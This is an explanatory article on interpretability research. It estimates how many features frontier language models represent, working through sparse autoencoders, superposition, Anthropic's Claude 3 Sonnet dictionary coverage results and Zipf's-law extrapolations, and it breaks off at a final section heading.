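# How many features frontier language models hold, and what it would cost to find them all

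## Features, dictionaries and what a feature count can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, think that a model represents properties of the text it processes, such as that a passage is in French, that a line of code contains an error, or that the subject is the Golden Gate Bridge. They call these properties features. Nobody knows how many features a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) holds. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, extracted about 12 million candidate features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). They thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, but they had no estimate of the full number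 and were not sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about it.

### Activation vectors and features

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds an activation vector for each token, which is a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Researchers often take their vectors from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

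The individual numbers rarely mean much. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, a single neuron (one entry of the vector inside a layer) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual hypothesis is therefore that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of values across all d entries. An activation vector x is then roughly a weighted sum:

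x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. On any one token, nearly all the fᵢ are zero. The number of nonzero fᵢ is the sparsity, k.

There is decent evidence that models represent features as directions. When Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and set its strength to ten times the highest value they had observed, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

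What counts as one feature is less settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it counts "cat plus car" as a feature alongside cat and car. "Any property that people can understand" is too narrow, because a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure that chemists have not yet described. They leaned towards a third definition, a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, but conceded that this is slightly circular.

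Some features may not be single directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and editing the activations in that plane changes the model's answers. The experiments don't settle whether this is one feature, two or seven, and the circle may still come from ordinary one-dimensional features that the model has squeezed together.

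### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a layer with d dimensions could hold at most d features. Superposition is the storage of more features than dimensions, using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature picks up some of the others.

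One case small enough to compute by hand, which Shi and colleagues work through, has three features in two dimensions. Place three arrows of length 1 at 120° to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1. With either of the others it is −0.5, and this overlap is the interference. Features in this example never have negative strengths, so any negative reading must be interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it.

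| True strengths | Stored vector | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly. When two features are equally active, each is recovered at half strength, and when one is much weaker than the other, the weaker one is lost. When all three are equally active, the stored vector is the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading it can distinguish the two cases.

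Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of tokens. Giving two features perpendicular directions and dropping the third would lose the third on the full 1% of tokens where it occurs. Superposition loses little information when features are rare, and most of the things a language model might represent are rare.

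The overlaps here are large because the arrows can't all be close to perpendicular in two dimensions. With thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller, but they still grow with the number of features per dimension. In the toy networks of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), they go from slight to substantial as that number rises.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike in the toy example, the arrows in a trained language model are unknown. Researchers look for them by training a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder or dictionary, on activation vectors collected from the model. This network has two layers and learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries out of a very large set. Each entry is called a latent, and the dictionary size, n, is the number of latents. Anthropic's papers call latents "features", which has caused a good deal of confusion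 because a latent may not match anything the model represents.

Since the aim is to undo superposition, n has to be larger than d. In the version that Gao and colleagues used, the encoder turns an activation vector x into n scores and keeps the k largest:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

The decoder rebuilds the vector from those k scores:

x̂ = Dz + b

Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared distance between the original and the copy, averaged over many tokens:

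loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

E is a table of n rows and d columns. Each row is a pattern, and its dot product with x − b gives the score for one latent. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. D has d rows and n columns. Column i is the direction that latent i contributes to the copy, and it is the dictionary's estimate of some wᵢ. The list b holds d numbers, which are subtracted from x at the start and added back at the end.

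Anthropic's dictionaries of 2023 and 2024 set no fixed k. Their encoder adds a learned offset to each score and applies a ReLU, and the loss has an extra term that grows with the scores:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the scores)

A larger λ pushes more scores to zero, so researchers control sparsity indirectly. Templeton and colleagues also weight each score in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking scores and lengthening columns. On Claude 3 Sonnet, their method gave an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token.

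Stronger methods exist for recovering a sparse list from a short vector. Bricken and colleagues chose this crude encoder partly because they worried that a stronger method could recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

A latent is dead if it did not activate over a large sample, usually 10 million tokens, and alive otherwise. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents. The number of alive latents is therefore a better measure of a dictionary's size than the total.

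Each latent has one row of E and one column of D, with d numbers in each, so a dictionary of n latents has about 2 × n × d parameters, plus a negligible number of offsets. In the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, d was 512. A dictionary of 4,096 latents for that layer has about 4 million parameters, and their largest, with 131,072 latents, has about 134 million. Companies do not usually publish the width of their frontier models, but at an assumed width of 10,000, a billion latents for a single layer would need 20 trillion parameters.

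Training a larger dictionary takes more compute. To find the k largest scores, the encoder must compute all n of them for every training token, and each is a dot product of length d. Templeton and colleagues state that, for a fixed d, compute scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps. A larger dictionary also needs more steps, so compute grows faster than n.

### Four counts under one name

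"The number of features" can refer to four quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to be close to one another.

The number of concepts that occur in a body of text is the same whichever model trains on it. The count covers every person, street, chemical compound and software library mentioned. The list has a very long tail. Under Zipf's law, the r-th most common item occurs about 1/r as often as the most common one, so the millionth is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth, and more text keeps turning up new items. A model does not need a separate feature for each concept. Templeton and colleagues note that a model could pick out New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

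One can also count the features that could fit in the model. This number depends on the model's width, numerical precision and number of parameters, and would be the same even if training had stored nothing. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that the literature calls capacity. The three-arrow example shows why the distinctions are needed, since three directions fit in the plane but no method can read every combination of them.

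A count can also cover only the features the model uses, meaning those that change what the model does when they are changed. This count matters most for understanding a model and is the hardest to get. Being able to read a property from the activations is weak evidence that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues report a test on a chess-playing network with random, untrained weights. A simple classifier could still read from it whether a player may castle, scoring 0.89 out of 1. Castling rights correlate with the move number, so the classifier didn't need the network to have learned a representation of the board. Models also use features to different degrees. In another experiment in the survey, removing one neuron that responded to French text raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Any count of features in use therefore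 has to set a minimum effect size.

Last, a feature count can mean the number of latents a dictionary finds. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, n, before training starts. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of the same model, but this 256-fold range is no reason to think the layer's own number of features varied. The team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that many of its latents probably overlap. Shi and colleagues note that the team explicitly said 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

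The main estimates of the number of features do not all count the same thing:

| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet | Latents: how many alive ones a dictionary needs before it is likely to hold one for a concept of a given rarity |
| Zipfian counts of entities and concepts | Concepts that occur in text |
| Geometry of an activation vector | Features that could fit at one layer |
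| Parameter memory | Features that could fit in the whole model, and so a ceiling on the features it uses |
| Error curve of a GPT-4 dictionary | Latents: how many a dictionary needs to rebuild activation vectors to a given accuracy |

None of the five measures the features in use directly. The best that any of them offers is an upper limit.

The idea that frontier models hold billions of features comes largely from the concept-frequency estimate. This estimate uses the inclusion threshold, the concept frequency at which a dictionary has an even chance of holding a latent for that concept. Templeton and colleagues found that the threshold falls as the number of alive latents rises, and inferred that a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. This relationship predicts how large a dictionary would need to be to include a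 concept that rare, but not how many such concepts the model has features for. The estimates from text, geometry and parameters bear on that second number.

The other question is whether a dictionary with billions of latents would take as much compute to train as the language model itself. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in all the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model had, and they called this untenable without far more efficient algorithms. They published no compute figures for either, and Anthropic has kept the model's size private, so checking the claim requires assumed numbers.

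## Claude 3 Sonnet: inferring dictionary size from concept frequency

The inclusion threshold comes from a test of how completely a set of dictionaries covered the subjects that Claude 3 Sonnet can discuss. Templeton and colleagues wanted to know, for instance, whether the dictionaries had a latent for every major world city. Anthropic published the results in May 2024 and posted the paper to arXiv in May 2026.

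The team trained three dictionaries on activation vectors from the same middle layer. They had 1,048,576 (1M), 4,194,304 (4M) and 33,554,432 (34M) latents. The training text resembled parts of Sonnet's own training data, but included no images or chat transcripts. Each dictionary accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

The share of dead latents rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the 1M dictionary to 35% in the 4M and 65% in the 34M. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million alive latents. The researchers expected better training to reduce the share that were dead.

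### Testing for one concept

To find out whether a dictionary had a latent for a given concept, the team went through three steps.

1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most strongly active latents and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responds to.
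3. A human rater read the five explanations and judged whether any of them singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent.

The rater's standard for a hit was fairly low. "Mid-20th century physicists" would not have counted as a hit for Feynman, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely would. So a hit doesn't mean that the dictionary has a latent specific to Feynman.

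The test could also miss latents that exist. Sonnet's dictionaries average up to about 300 active latents per token, and the rater saw explanations for only five. Strength of activation is not a great guide to relevance. In another experiment in the paper, the team gave Sonnet a sentence in which John asks to be alone and looked at how it predicted that John feels sad. Excluding latents that respond to the start of any text, two of the three strongest were for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". The latent for sadness mattered far more to the prediction but was not in the top three.

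With the 34M dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs. Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found.

That is a reasonable guess, but the borough result doesn't establish it. To list the boroughs, the model must have stored their names somewhere in its parameters, but it doesn't need a separate direction for each one in the middle layer, the only layer the dictionaries covered. Sonnet might represent a lesser-known borough there by combining more general features, as in the New York City example. The researchers also noted that the rebuilt activation vector may contain the information even without a dedicated latent.

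### One over the number of alive latents

The team then found that whether a concept had a latent depended mostly on how often people write about it. Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, while elements that rarely or never appear in it did not.

To measure this, the team picked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). Each concept could be expressed by a single, fairly unambiguous word, and the concepts covered a wide range of frequencies. The team estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the dictionaries' training text.

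In each dictionary, more common concepts were more likely to have a latent. The inclusion threshold, the frequency at which this chance passes 50%, was similar across the four categories. In all three dictionaries, it was slightly lower than one divided by the number of that dictionary's alive latents.

| Dictionary | Total latents | Dead | Alive latents | One over alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
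| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |
| Extrapolated | – | – | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion tokens |

The last two columns are calculated from the total and the dead share. The measured thresholds are slightly below the values in the last column, so each dictionary reached slightly rarer concepts than expected from those values.

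The evidence for a single rule comes from rescaling. The team multiplied each concept's frequency by the dictionary's number of alive latents and plotted the three curves again, and they approximately overlapped. This means that one quantity predicts coverage in all three dictionaries:

chance of a latent ≈ S(f × n)

Here f is the concept's frequency per token, n is the number of alive latents, and S is an S-shaped curve that passes 50% when f × n is slightly below 1. For a concept that occurs once in 4 million tokens, f × n is about 0.26 in the 1M dictionary, 0.68 in the 4M and 2.9 in the 34M. The concept has less than a 50% chance of having a latent in the 1M dictionary and roughly a 50% chance in the 4M, and it is well past the 50% point in the 34M. Templeton and colleagues speculated in a footnote that Zipf's law may explain the pattern.

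The rule works for the number of alive latents, not the total number. The largest of the three dictionaries has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only 11 times as many alive ones, and the drop in the threshold matches the 11-fold difference.

### Extrapolating to a billion

If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, f × n reaches 1 when n is a billion. Templeton and colleagues gave this as the rough dictionary size at which to expect a latent that "uniquely represents" the concept.

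A dictionary with a billion alive latents has an even chance of containing a latent for a one-in-a-billion concept, so finding most concepts that rare would take more latents. The test was also looser than "uniquely" implies, since the rater accepted a latent for mid-century physicists with an emphasis on Feynman. Both points suggest that the real requirement is somewhat higher than a billion.

A billion alive latents is about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had, and the rule comes from only three dictionaries that differ 11-fold, which don't determine the slope very well. If the threshold actually falls as 1/n^0.9 rather than 1/n, the difference would move it by only about 28% over the range the team tested. That would be hard to notice in curves that overlap approximately.

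| Threshold falls as n to the power | Alive latents needed for a one-in-a-billion concept |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 3 billion |
| 0.9 | about 1.6 billion |
| 1.0 | 1 billion |
| 1.1 | about 660 million |

So a moderate error in the slope would leave the order of magnitude roughly the same. The extrapolation would fail if the relationship changed somewhere between 12 million and a billion latents, and the three Sonnet dictionaries provide no evidence about that range.

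Rare concepts also need more training data. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times before a dictionary learns a latent for it, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of latents. Templeton and colleagues made this assumption but gave no figure for the number of appearances. If it were 1,000, a dictionary aimed at concepts that occur once in a billion tokens would have to train on a trillion tokens.

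### How much the measurement can bear

The frequencies are rough estimates. A search for " gold " misses "gold," and "gold." and the word for gold in other languages, although many of Sonnet's latents respond to a concept in several languages. It also misses passages that describe a thing without naming it. The team pointed out the opposite error, that a search for the metal "lead" also counts the verb. If the search undercounts every concept by about the same factor, the thresholds all shift together and the relationship stays proportional. If it undercounts rare concepts more than common ones, or the reverse, the slope is wrong too.

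A more serious limitation is the choice of concepts. Elements, cities, animals and foods have names that one can search for, but the team also found latents for concepts without searchable names, such as sarcasm and errors in computer programs. Nobody has measured whether such latents follow the same threshold, or what share of the 12 million they make up.

It is also unclear whether Sonnet only forms a distinct feature for a concept that was common enough in its own training text, or whether the dictionary only finds a feature that was common enough in the dictionary's training text. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these explanations because the two bodies of text were very similar. The difference matters a lot for the extrapolation. If the dictionary's text is the limit, a larger dictionary with more data will keep finding rarer features, but if Sonnet's own training is the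 limit, features will run out at some rarity, however large the dictionary.

The count of alive latents could miss rare ones, because the team checked for dead latents on a sample of only 10 million tokens. If a latent in the 34M dictionary activates only on one word, and that word occurs on average once in 12 million tokens, the latent has about a 43% chance of never activating in a sample of that size and being counted as dead. This probably affected few latents in practice, because most activate on more than a single word. Just under 300 latents were active per token on average, so the average alive latent activated about once per 39,000 tokens, though a small number of very common latents raise that average frequency. In a dictionary with a billion latents, however, almost all of the rarest would look dead in a sample of 10 million tokens. Checking the extrapolation would require a sample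 of several billion tokens.

### Why frequency might decide what a dictionary learns

No later study appears to have repeated the coverage test on another large model, so the evidence for the rule's constant, slightly below one, still comes from three dictionaries from one team. The weaker claim that dictionaries learn common features before rare ones has more support.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derived it from the training objective. Suppose every feature is either present or absent, and feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens. Without a latent, the feature costs one unit of loss whenever it occurs, because the dictionary fails to rebuild it. With a latent, it costs only the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1. The average saving from giving feature i a latent is therefore

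pᵢ × (1 − λ)

The benefit of giving a feature its own latent is proportional to how common the feature is. A second latent for the same feature adds no benefit, so the best use of N latents is one each for the N most common features.

In that simplified setting, the inclusion threshold can also be used to count features. If N latents cover the N most common features, and the rarest of these occurs about once in N tokens, then about N features occur at least once in N tokens. For the 34M dictionary, this would mean that Sonnet's middle layer has about 12 million features that occur at least once in 12 million tokens. If the rule held at a billion, about a billion features would occur at least once in a billion tokens. This is the most direct way to estimate the model's feature count from the Sonnet result, but it assumes that each latent matches exactly one feature. There is some reason to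 doubt that, because the team found that a single San Francisco latent in the 1M dictionary corresponds to eleven more specific ones in the 34M dictionary.

Michaud and colleagues also showed how the rule could break down. Some features may have a continuous shape, like the circle for days of the week. In an experiment with points on a circle, dictionaries kept reducing their loss slightly by using more latents, each covering a shorter arc. If a very common feature behaves this way, giving it another latent can reduce the loss more than giving a rare feature its first. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind took up so many latents that a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

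A dictionary like that would have 100 million alive latents but the inclusion threshold of a much smaller one. If this had been happening increasingly in Sonnet, the rescaled curves should have drifted apart as the dictionaries grew, but they approximately overlap up to 12 million alive latents. It could still start in larger dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues did not settle whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows how common the true features are or what shapes they have. When they trained dictionaries on shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, extra latents soon stopped helping.

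The nearest thing to a later test of the idea used embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for tasks such as search. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assumed that a fixed set of features exists and proved that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with those most common in the dictionary's training data. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, from 8,192 to 131,072. If larger dictionaries merely rearranged their latents, the matches would probably disappear at some point.

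They also trained dictionaries on five different bodies of text and found that any two shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions in data, the overlap was usually zero and never above 15%. This suggests that a dictionary's training text determines which features turn up, a question the Sonnet team left open. The experiments did not measure an inclusion threshold, and the largest dictionary was about 90 times smaller than the alive portion of the 34M dictionary. The theory also depends on choosing the right sparsity.

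A dictionary's coverage may not keep rising with frequency for the most common items, at least for tokens in an early layer. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) looked at first-layer latents that respond to one particular token in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Of these latents, 66.5% were for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th by frequency, and only 5.7% were for the 1,000 most common. The suggested explanation is that very common words like "the" depend so much on context that the model represents them in other ways. Rare tokens were also under-represented, which fits the Sonnet result.

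Chance also affects which features a dictionary learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. On Pythia-160M, a small research model, the share of latents that two dictionaries had in common fell as the dictionaries grew. In one comparison of several dictionaries, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. Many of these were active more often than the latents that every dictionary had found, which is hard to explain if dictionaries learn features strictly in order of frequency. The Sonnet team reported one dictionary of each size. A second 34M dictionary would probably have a similar threshold, since the threshold averages over hundreds of concepts, but it might well cover different boroughs.

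Two other studies bear on whether rarity itself is the cause. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that researchers should check whether repeated training runs find the same features, used artificial data in which the correct features were known and their frequencies followed a Zipf-like distribution. When the dictionaries had far fewer latents than there were features, they divided their latents unevenly among groups of features with different frequencies. In a test with photographs of birds, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) attributed one failure to the rarity of purple underparts, which appear in so few of the pictures that the dictionary learned no latent for them.

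The bird study also scored how well a dictionary's latents matched a list of human-labelled concepts. The score rose steadily with dictionary size, even for untrained dictionaries. A larger dictionary has more latents that can match a concept by chance, which could also inflate the results of coverage tests. Templeton and colleagues described no untrained baseline. Their rater saw only five explanations per concept whatever the dictionary's size, which should limit the effect, but an untrained dictionary of 34 million latents would have been a useful comparison.

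### From a billion latents to a billion concepts

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features in Sonnet and did not claim that there were a billion. Over the following year, two people at Anthropic gave estimates.

In July 2024 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the paper's authors, wrote a short piece on the missing features for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal posts meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Olah started from 13 million features, slightly more than the paper's 12 million. Among them were features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude could also discuss small coffee shops in the city and answer questions about which streets intersect. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, and concluded that there are at least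 two orders of magnitude more features, and probably more than that, which would mean at least 1.3 billion.

This second estimate reaches the same number without using the inclusion threshold, but the argument is too weak to be very reassuring. It has the same gap as the argument from the London boroughs, because the model can answer questions about an intersection without having a feature for it. It also applies a ratio from city geography to everything in the dictionary. Places, people and products do include many obscure examples, but it is much less obvious that there are a hundred undiscovered features for every known one that concerns grammar, tone or programming syntax.

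Olah also suggested that most features might be permanently out of reach. He thought models might have many features that each memorise a specific piece of text, and that without significant breakthroughs it may be effectively impossible to resolve features rarer than some level. He compared them to dark matter, which astronomers know about only through its influence on things they can see. But he ended the piece's title with a question mark, called the rare features less important because they seldom come up, and left open whether much more efficient methods might find them. The term "dark matter" caught on. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), for example, proposes specialised dictionaries for rare concepts in a particular domain.

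Another post in the same collection shows that rare features are hard to study even when a dictionary has found them. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, about 20 million tokens in all, for passages on four subjects that had their own latents. It found too few passages about one of them, the Golden Gate Bridge, to test that latent. The sample would need to be dozens of times larger to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

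In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that it thought the true number of concepts could be at least a billion in "even a small model". The essay gives no derivation or source for the larger figure. Amodei also recalls that when Anthropic's researchers first ran into superposition, some time after they began studying language models in 2021, they quickly realised that models likely contained billions of concepts. On that account, the belief came before the Sonnet dictionaries and does not depend on them.

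The "over 30 million" figure seems to be the full size of the 34M dictionary, including the 65% of latents that were dead. The paper reports about 12 million alive latents, so the essay overstates what Anthropic had found by a factor of nearly three. The phrase "even a small model" also goes beyond the published evidence, since Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model and the team had not run the coverage test on a smaller one. Amodei did hedge with "we believe" and "may", and he could have been drawing on unpublished work.

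## Zipf's law and counts of entities and concepts

Another way to estimate the number of features, which needs no dictionary, is to count the things in the training text that a model has read about often enough to learn, and assume it has one feature for each. Olah argued this way informally about San Francisco's coffee shops. He made the same argument about people, noting that Claude knew who he was although his team at Anthropic was far from finding a feature for him.

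Turning this into a number requires an estimate of how quickly concepts become rarer further down the list. Zipf's law provides one and may also explain the inclusion threshold in the Sonnet dictionaries.

### From Zipf's law to the threshold

The law is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described it for words in the 1930s, although according to *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) Estoup had published the finding in 1916. It holds approximately in almost all languages. Interpretability researchers applied it to features, at first by assuming that it held. For example, the simulated features in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) have frequencies inversely proportional to their rank to the power 1.1.

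Some support came later from *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which tested dictionaries that fix in advance how many tokens each latent may be active on. Dictionaries did better when these numbers followed Zipf's law than when they were the same for every latent. The gain was more than 10% on a measure of how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt vectors.

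Suppose concepts follow Zipf's law, so the concept of rank r has a frequency of c/r per token, where c is the frequency of the most common concept. A dictionary that holds exactly the n most common concepts then has an inclusion threshold of c/n, the frequency of the rarest concept it holds. Templeton and colleagues measured a threshold slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of alive latents, so c must be slightly below 1.

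This would explain why their three coverage curves overlapped after rescaling. Multiplying c/n by n gives c, whatever the size of the dictionary.

It also has a testable consequence. Adding up the frequencies of the n most common concepts gives the average number of concept mentions per token:

c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ c × (ln n + 0.58)

For n = 12 million, ln n is 16.3. With c = 1, a token would mention about 17 of those concepts on average.

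### Whether 17 concepts per token is plausible

If concepts are named things, 17 is far too many. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the entities mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. It found 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in 3.6 billion tokens, or about 0.11 mentions per token. Under Zipf's law, this gives a c of about 0.007. Ordinary web text probably mentions entities less often than an encyclopedia does.

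So nearly all of the 17 would have to be something other than named entities. That is possible if "concept" is broad enough. For example, the last token of "The physicist Richard Feynman" is a surname, is part of an English noun phrase, and refers to a person, a physicist and an American. Sonnet's dictionaries had up to about 300 active latents per token, so 17 would not be excessive by that standard.

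Country names give another check. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted mentions of countries in the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, combining variants such as "U.S.A." and "the U.S." China appeared 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. OLMo-2 trained on about 4 trillion tokens, according to Gottesman and colleagues, so China appeared about once in 9,000 tokens and Luxembourg about once in 590,000.

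With c = 1, China would be roughly the 9,000th most common concept and Luxembourg the 590,000th. China's rank seems reasonable if the list includes common words, topics and grammatical constructions. It is harder to think of 590,000 concepts more common than Luxembourg, though it may be possible if combinations such as "complaint about a late delivery" count.

The threshold could also be 1/n with fewer concepts. Suppose only one latent in ten covers a new concept, and the rest subdivide concepts the dictionary already covers, as the eleven San Francisco latents did. A dictionary with n latents then holds only the n/10 most common concepts, and its threshold is 10c/n. Matching the measured 1/n requires c = 0.1. The average then falls to about 1.5 mentions per token, and the number of concepts that occur at least once in a billion tokens falls from a billion to 100 million. The coverage test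 would give the same result in both cases, so it can't establish c by itself.

### How far down the list a model could learn

A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears 15,000 times in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on that much text might learn considerably rarer concepts than those in Templeton and colleagues' extrapolation.

What follows is illustrative arithmetic, not a published estimate. Suppose that the corpus has 15 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as OLMo-2's, and that a model needs 1,000 mentions to learn a concept. Let the concept of rank r have a frequency of c/r^s, where s is the Zipf exponent and the basic law has s = 1. A concept gets enough mentions if

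15 trillion × c / r^s ≥ 1,000

With c = 1, the rarest concept that qualifies has rank (15 billion)^(1/s), which is 15 billion if the exponent s is 1 and about 300 million if it is 1.2.

| Mentions needed | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 billion | 14 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 1,000 | 15 billion | 1.8 billion | 300 million |
| 10,000 | 1.5 billion | 220 million | 44 million |

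A small error in the exponent changes the count more than a large error in the number of mentions required. Increasing the exponent from 1.0 to 1.2 reduces the count about 50-fold, while requiring ten times as many mentions reduces it at most tenfold.

The exponent for features is unknown. For one estimate, Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often each was active. On a log-log plot, the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. They took this to mean that feature frequencies fall with an exponent of about 1.5 to 1.7. This looks like a slip, because the exponent is the slope without its minus sign, which would be 0.57 to 0.74. The slopes also cover only fairly common latents.

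Their other method, which they called highly speculative, was to assume that a language model improves with size because it learns rarer and rarer features. Under that assumption, published measurements of the improvement imply an exponent of 1.07 or 1.34, depending on the study. In the calculation above, an exponent of 1.07 would give 3.2 billion concepts, and 1.34 would give 39 million.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured an exponent of 1.23 for 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works. They noted that Michaud and colleagues had found an exponent of about 1.24 for the units of skill that a small Pythia model learns. An exponent of 1.23 gives about 190 million concepts.

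### Bends in the curve

Real frequencies don't have to follow a single power law from the most common items to the rarest. In the OpenAlex list, Smith and colleagues found an exponent of about 1.0 among broad fields, rising to 3 or 4 among niche topics. If features behave like this, a curve fitted to common concepts will greatly overestimate the number of rare ones.

The Sonnet results limit where such a bend could start. With an exponent of 1.2 and c = 1, the 12-millionth concept would be mentioned about once in 310 million tokens, but the measured threshold for 12 million alive latents was close to once in 12 million. If each latent covers one concept, the simplest curve that fits the measurements falls as 1/r down to rank 12 million and steepens only after that.

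In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the 12-millionth concept on this curve would come up 1.25 million times. The number of mentions then has to fall another 1,250-fold to reach 1,000. How many more concepts fit in before that happens depends on the exponent beyond the bend:

| Exponent beyond rank 12 million | Concepts with at least 1,000 mentions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 billion |
| 1.2 | 4.6 billion |
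| 2 | 420 million |
| 3 | 130 million |

The estimate is billions of concepts if the Zipf curve bends mildly, and a few hundred million at most if it bends sharply. If only one latent in ten covers a new concept, every figure in the table is ten times smaller.

The OpenAlex exponents of 3 or 4 may exaggerate the bend, because people choose which topics get an index entry, and an index that leaves out most obscure topics will have a steeper tail than the text itself. But there is no evidence that an exponent of exactly 1 holds for another three orders of magnitude beyond Sonnet's dictionaries.

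### How many mentions a model needs

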